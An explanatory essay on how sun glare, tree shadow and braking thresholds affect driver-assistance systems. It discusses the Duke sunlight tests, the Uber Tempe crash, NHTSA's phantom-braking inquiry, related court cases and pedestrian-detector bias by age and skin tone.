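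People put on sunglasses when they drive into a low sun, so the glare that impairs the forward camera can also lead drivers to hide their eyes from the driver-monitoring camera. In July 2026, somebody filmed a Tesla driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway. The video illustrates the problem but does not prove that the sunglasses defeated that camera, because it does not show what the car's monitoring detected.

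The sun rarely shines into the forward camera and the cabin camera at once, because they face opposite directions. When the car drives towards the sun, the cabin camera records a brightly lit face, perhaps with a hard shadow from the visor across it. When the sun is behind the car, it is more likely to shine through the rear window into the cabin camera's lens. Many cabin cameras reduce these effects by lighting the face with their own infrared lamps and filtering out most other light. Infrared also passes through some sunglasses. How well the monitoring works in sunlight therefore depends on the design.

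Striped shadows from trees can also upset the exposure of an in-car camera that films the driver's face, as Wang and colleagues noted in the heart-rate experiment described earlier. A gaze tracker may cope much better, because it doesn't rely on the tiny changes in skin colour used to measure a pulse.

When the camera cannot see the driver's eyes, a car can check for hands on the wheel instead, but this does not confirm that the driver is looking at the road.

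### Six cars on a sunny highway

Researchers at Duke University ran one of the few experiments on sunlight and driver alerts, reported in *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022). They rented three cars of each of two models, which they call A and B. An experienced test driver took each car along a 4.5-mile stretch of North Carolina highway at 70 miles an hour, 20 times in each direction. The sun was more than 40 degrees above the horizon for half of the 240 trips and between 4 and 20 degrees above it for the other half. The driver kept both hands off the wheel until the car signaled to put them back.

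Nearly all the alerts were these routine requests to touch the wheel rather than warnings that the car could not see. The table shows how many each model gave and how many came when the sun was visible ahead.

| Model and sun | Hands-on-wheel alerts | Alerts with the sun visible ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A, high sun | 122 | 24 |
| A, low sun | 136 | 28 |
| B, high sun | 292 | 44 |
| B, low sun | 317 | 121 |

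For Model A, the share of alerts that came with the sun in view was about the same whether the sun was high or low. For Model B, it rose from 15% to 38%, far more than chance would explain. Cummings and colleagues suggest that Model B may treat glare as a higher risk and prompt drivers to put their hands on the wheel more often.

The totals suggest a simpler explanation, that Model B's alerts ran on something like a timer and the sun may have been in view for more of its low-sun trips, because of clouds, trees or the hour of the test. More of the alerts would then have coincided with the sun by chance. Low sun raised Model B's alerts by only 9%, less than the 11% increase for Model A, and its prompts to hold the wheel came about every 34 seconds, with little variation. The study can't rule out this explanation because the team checked for the sun only when an alert appeared and didn't record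 how long it was in view between alerts.

The experiment is more informative about how long a car goes without alerting the driver. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels more than a kilometre in 34 seconds. Model A's longest gap between alerts was 130 seconds, or about four kilometres at that speed, and on eight trips it never alerted the driver to hold the wheel. Most alerts were silent icons, which a distracted driver may not see, so Cummings and colleagues recommend adding a sound.

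Low sun caused no disengagements in this test. The only two steering suspensions, both in Model A, happened with the sun high. But half of the low-sun trips headed away from the sun, and on the others, trees and passing cars sometimes hid it. Bauchwitz and Cummings had earlier found a possible link between the sun's position and how late a car asked the driver to take over after losing the lane markings. The link is tentative, but it bears more directly on whether the warning comes in time than the routine alerts do.

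A second Duke test, on a closed track under a high sun, shows that warnings can vary even in good light. The same six cars drove at 40 miles an hour toward an inflatable pedestrian that was timed to just clear their path. Model A did not detect it in any of 120 trials. Model B displayed a pedestrian icon in 99% of trials and braked in about 85%, but in 63% the icon was the only alert. One of the three Model B cars detected the pedestrian roughly 100 feet later than the other two, which at that speed means 1.7 seconds less warning, even though all three were from the same model year.

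### Data that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a record of every time FSD encountered poor visibility, whether or not a crash followed. Each entry would need to show when the view deteriorated, when the software detected the problem, the time and type of any alert, and when the driver took over. Analysts could then calculate how often drivers had the 4.6 seconds that an average person needs to stop from 30 metres a second, and how often someone slower to react would have had enough time. Cars may not log when the view deteriorated, because a system that fails to detect glare can't record when it began. Someone would have to find that moment in the video afterwards.

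Crash counts also need to be compared with the miles driven in the same conditions. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but not for mileage in glare or fog. Suppose FSD had covered a billion miles by the time of the nine crashes. If 1% of those miles were in poor visibility, the rate was one crash per 1.1 million poor-visibility miles. If only 0.1% were, the rate was ten times as high.

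In a letter to NHTSA dated 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal argue that the agency's crash reporting rules leave this gap for every manufacturer (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Companies must report certain crashes, but not how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive. The senators want NHTSA to require companies to report both, along with road type and operating conditions. They also object to Tesla redacting the details of its crash reports, and add that the company's automated records may miss a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications.

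Whether a crash counts as an FSD crash also depends on how recently the system was active. According to the letter, Tesla's safety statistics count a crash if FSD was active within five seconds before it. NHTSA's general reporting order uses 30 seconds, and its visibility investigation uses 15. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 150 metres in five seconds, 450 in 15 and 900 in 30. Suppose glare makes the system disengage, and the driver swerves and hits a barrier eight seconds later. Both of NHTSA's definitions would include that crash, but Tesla's would leave it out even though a poor handover caused it.

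An experiment on a closed track could answer the question about the driver more directly. Researchers could put ordinary drivers in a dual-control car, send it towards a soft target with a low sun ahead, and trigger an alert at different distances. Half the drivers would get a silent yellow message, and the other half would get the same message with a chime. Repeating the runs with the sun behind the car would show how many seconds the dazzle adds to the drivers' response time. A safety driver would need to be able to brake at any moment, and the team would have only about an hour of suitable light at each end of the day.

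None of this would capture errors caused by striped shadow, which may leave no alert in the records. To find them, Tesla or NHTSA would have to count how often drivers corrected the steering or overrode the brakes without a warning from the car, then compare the counts for sunny and cloudy drives, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

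## Would better perception still leave a moral choice?

A driver who presses the accelerator to cancel a needless slowdown is correcting a software error. Engineers could reduce needless slowdowns by making the car less ready to brake, but it would then also brake less often for people it detects only faintly.

A detector usually gives each object a score, and engineers choose the threshold score at which the car reacts. Lowering the threshold makes the car miss fewer hazards but brake unnecessarily more often. A better detector can reduce both errors, but somebody still has to set its threshold.

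### When to brake for a doubtful shape

The choice depends on the probability p that the hazard is real, the harm F caused by false braking, and the harm M caused by missing a real hazard. F and M include harm of every kind, including injury and fright.

If the car brakes, its expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because it pays F only when nothing is there. If it drives on, the expected cost is p × M. Braking is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

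p > F / (F + M)

The rule assumes that braking always prevents the harm and costs nothing when the hazard is real.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one dark patch in 100,000 on shaded roads hides an obstacle, and the detector finds 99% of the obstacles but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless patches. Among ten million patches, 100 hide obstacles. The detector flags 99 of these and about 10,000 harmless patches, so only about 1% of its flags mark real obstacles.

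If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as harmful as braking falsely, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard is above 0.1%, so it should brake for these flags. If missing a hazard is only 50 times as harmful, the threshold is about 2% and the car should drive on. Adding up the total harm, with each false braking as one unit, supports the same decisions. At a ratio of 1,000, braking at every flag causes about 11,000 units of harm, including the harm from the one obstacle the detector misses, while ignoring every flag causes 100,000. At a ratio of 50, braking causes about 10,050 units and ignoring the flags causes 5,000.

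Trees 10 metres apart cast 100 bands of shade per kilometre. A car that wrongly flags 0.1% of them would brake needlessly once every 10 kilometres, about four times as often as the Tesla in the IIHS test slowed at tree shadows.

### How a better detector narrows the disagreement

Suppose engineers reduce the false flags while the detector still finds 99% of obstacles.

| Harmless patches wrongly flagged | Chance that a flag is real | Braking is right if a missed hazard is at least this many times as costly |
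|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 101 |
| 0.01% | 9% | 10 |
| 0.001% | 50% | 1 |

With the second detector, someone who puts the ratio at 50 and someone who puts it at 1,000 agree that the car should brake. They disagree only about patches whose probability lies between 0.1% and 2%. A better detector leaves fewer patches in that range because it more often gives probabilities close to 0% or 100%, but it doesn't settle which ratio is right.

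The car can also respond in stages. Suppose slowing gently is a tenth as bad as braking hard and prevents half the harm. Even at a ratio of 50, slowing is worthwhile above a probability of about 0.4%, so the car should slow for flags with a 1% probability and use the extra time to look again.

### The second that Uber's car waited

Uber's self-driving team faced this trade-off before one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The crash happened at night on a road with streetlights, so neither glare nor tree shadow explains it. The car carried lidar and radar as well as cameras.

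NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk.

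The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, for any emergency that needed harder braking than the system's normal limits allowed. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert her that the pause had begun. Uber told investigators it had added the pause because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

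After the one-second delay, the car still did not brake hard. Uber allowed full automated braking only if it could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the impact point when it recognised the emergency. If it had started braking at once under that limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes, but they suggest that the pause was only one of several settings that favoured a smooth ride over hard braking.

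The Volvo's own emergency braking system could have intervened, but Uber disabled it whenever the car drove itself. Volvo later simulated the crash with the braking system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming the sensors worked ideally. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Uber's worry about false alarms had some basis. Its automated test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many followed sudden braking, but a car that often brakes hard for no reason would be more likely to be hit from behind.

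After the crash, Uber shortened the pause in steps, then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, down from 45, so the result doesn't show that the pause had been unnecessary at the higher speed.

Better perception did more to remove the conflict between preventing a death and avoiding hard braking for false alarms. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough to avoid that trade-off.

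The investigators named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of several contributing factors. They also concluded that designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. That design was a decision about trade-offs, and better sensors would not have changed it.

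### Fewer false alarms, at an unknown price

NHTSA's inquiry into false braking by Teslas concerned the opposite error. The agency opened the inquiry on 16 February 2022, listing 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars, and closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then, it had counted 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, almost all from Tesla's own records.

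The agency judged that the hazard to drivers was low. The cars stayed in their lanes, drivers usually pressed the accelerator to end the slowdown, and the gap to the car behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of one part of F. With no known crash in 25,900 reports, the true crash rate is probably below about one in 8,600, provided that the reports are typical and that a crash would have come to light. Even if such a crash were as bad as a missed hazard, braking would be justified at a hazard probability of about 0.01% if crash risk were the only harm considered, and the 1% flags in the earlier example are well above that. Most of the case for a higher threshold must come from other harms, such as frightened passengers and drivers who stop using the system.

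The estimate applies only to the kind of slowdown in those reports, which a driver could cut short by pressing the accelerator. A driverless car has nobody to do that, and braking to a stop on a fast road is more dangerous than slowing by 10 or 20 miles an hour.

False-braking reports fell sharply after Tesla updated its software in early 2022. A better detector would reduce these reports, but so would a higher threshold for braking, which would also make the car miss more real hazards. Complaint counts aren't enough to tell the two apart, because drivers usually report a failure to brake only if they crash or nearly crash.

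Three days after closing the inquiry, NHTSA sent Tesla the letter in which it asked what trade-offs had followed from reducing false braking in poor visibility. For every such update since April 2023, NHTSA also asked how Tesla had made the reduction, for example by "threshold tuning" or by using a larger dataset. It requested the cut-off scores of the software that detects poor visibility, and the reasons for any change to them.

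Answers would show whether Tesla accepted more missed hazards in glare and fog in exchange for a smoother ride. They might not cover striped shadow, because the agency's definition of reduced visibility does not clearly include it.

### What the courts have looked at

Car buyers have brought most of the court cases over false braking. In January 2025, the regional court in Traunstein, Germany, found a Model 3's Autopilot defective and unfit for normal use. An engineer had tested the car for more than 700 kilometres, according to Carscoops. On a motorway, it suddenly braked from 140 to 96 km/h for no apparent reason, forcing the traffic behind to swerve and brake. He ended the test early for his own safety.

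That slowdown makes F look much larger than the American reports do. A following car that kept its speed would then have closed a 40-metre gap in just over three seconds. The harm from false braking depends heavily on the traffic behind, so a car with a rear camera could use a lower braking threshold on an empty road than in dense traffic.

*Tesla autopilot deemed defective by German court* (2025), which relays a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt, calls the court's ruling the first to confirm phantom braking in a Tesla. *Tesla Forced to Reimburse Owner Over Autopilot Problems* (Hope, 2022) reports that a Munich court had already ordered the company to refund most of the price of a Model X in a case that involved phantom braking. An expert had found that the same car did not reliably recognise obstacles, such as a road that narrowed at a construction site. A car that brakes for nothing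 and also misses real obstacles has a poor detector, and engineers can improve it without sacrificing anyone's safety for someone else's comfort.

But in a later German case, OLG Bamberg (2025), an appeal court ruled in December against a Model 3 owner who alleged phantom braking, among other faults, and wanted his €65,020 back. According to the published summary, a buyer whose car has faulty digital functions can end the contract for those functions but cannot return the whole car.

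In November 2024, a Chicago judge allowed a proposed class action to proceed on the claim that Tesla had concealed phantom braking from buyers, but dismissed other claims, according to Lawyer Monthly's *Tesla to Face Partial 'Phantom Braking' Lawsuit, Rules U.S. Judge* (2024). The Tesla owners who sued also say that false collision warnings raised their insurance premiums. An Australian class action on behalf of about 10,000 owners, filed in February 2025, had not reached trial by September 2026. Tesla denies misrepresenting its cars.

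These cases give a carmaker a reason to reduce false braking. The $243 million verdict over the Key Largo crash also gives it a reason to avoid missing hazards, but such crashes are much rarer than customers annoyed by false braking.

### Whose risk the threshold trades

The formula treats F and M as if one person bore both. On the road, the people in the car and the driver behind bear the consequences of false braking, while a pedestrian may bear those of a missed hazard. Critics of the trolley problem would rather discuss this kind of everyday risk.

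The risk may also be unequal among pedestrians. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors. They reported that detection accuracy was 19.67% higher for adults than for children and 7.52% higher for people with light skin than for people with dark skin. The skin-tone gap widened when brightness or contrast was low. A revised version of the paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports a similar age gap of 20.14% but no longer includes skin tone among its headline findings.

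An earlier study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) by Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern, also found that detectors performed worse on people with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference.

The age gap is easier to explain, since a child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. One possible cause of the skin-tone gap is that darker skin reflects less light, which leaves a weaker signal in deep shade. But clothes cover most of a pedestrian, so a dark coat might matter more than skin. Skin tone is also hard to label in a small, dim image, and Li and colleagues had only 3,513 skin-tone labels, compared with 20,115 for age.

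Both studies tested researchers' detectors on recorded images. A car's cameras capture the same pedestrian in many successive frames, and the car may also have lidar, so the results don't measure the risk from any car on sale. Neither study measured detection under striped shadow.

They do give a reason to ask how one threshold affects different people. Suppose that under trees a detector misses 10 in every 1,000 adults and 50 in every 1,000 children. Lowering the threshold until it misses only 10 in every 1,000 children might raise false braking from once to three times every 100 kilometres. Passengers would put up with more false braking so that the car missed fewer children.

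The average can hide this choice. If children make up one in 20 of the pedestrians in the test, the detector finds 98.8% of pedestrians overall, and a carmaker could meet a 98% target without noticing the gap. Better training could close the gap, but training that mainly improved detection of adults would raise the average without improving detection of children.

### If this is only engineering, who sets the ratio?

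Many engineers would reply that weighing two kinds of error is routine. A smoke alarm that never reacted to burnt toast would also react late to some fires, and its designers choose a sensitivity without debating ethics. Road authorities similarly put a value on preventing a death when deciding which junctions to rebuild.

The reply is right that a car needs no new ethical theory to brake under trees. With a good detector, the car would take the same action over a wide range of ratios, and slowing gently deals with many of the remaining cases. But whereas a household with a smoke alarm suffers both the false alarms and the fires, a carmaker that raises its braking threshold pleases its customers partly by putting people outside the car at greater risk. That isn't fair just because the calculation is routine.

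In the United States, the carmaker largely makes this choice, in software that it can change by remote update. Regulators usually examine the choice only after complaints or crashes. Some companies may never write down a cost ratio and may just adjust the threshold until test drivers stop complaining.

Outsiders could still work out the ratio from the threshold. If a car brakes whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds t, it behaves as if

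M / F = (1 − t) / t

A threshold of 2% implies that a missed hazard is 49 times as bad as false braking, and a threshold of 0.1% implies 999 times. These ratios hold only if the software's probabilities are accurate, so that about two in every 100 objects it rates at 2% are real hazards.

A carmaker would therefore have to disclose the threshold for each software version, along with its false alarms and missed hazards in low sun, fog and striped shade. Separate figures for adults and children would show whether the system misses one group more often. In its letter, NHTSA asks for some of this but not for detection rates by type of pedestrian, and Tesla can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential. A regulator could publish the error rates and the implied ratio without revealing how the neural network works.

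Past thresholds may be harder to recover. In the Australian case, the owners' lawyer complained that Tesla had produced only 2,000 documents after eight months, according to The Star's *Australian judge criticises Tesla for 'gobsmacking' slow progress in class action lawsuit* (2026). Tesla says its engineers continuously edit live platforms that keep no record of what they contained on a given date, according to Reuters' *Judge may order expert access to Tesla engineering systems* (2026). The judge suggested appointing an independent expert with direct access to those systems, and the case was due back in court on 12 November 2026.

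An expert could recover an old threshold only if the systems still store it. Requiring carmakers to archive the threshold and test results with every release would avoid that problem. Regulators could then set a minimum ratio, and a company that wanted fewer false alarms would have to build a better detector instead of accepting more missed pedestrians.
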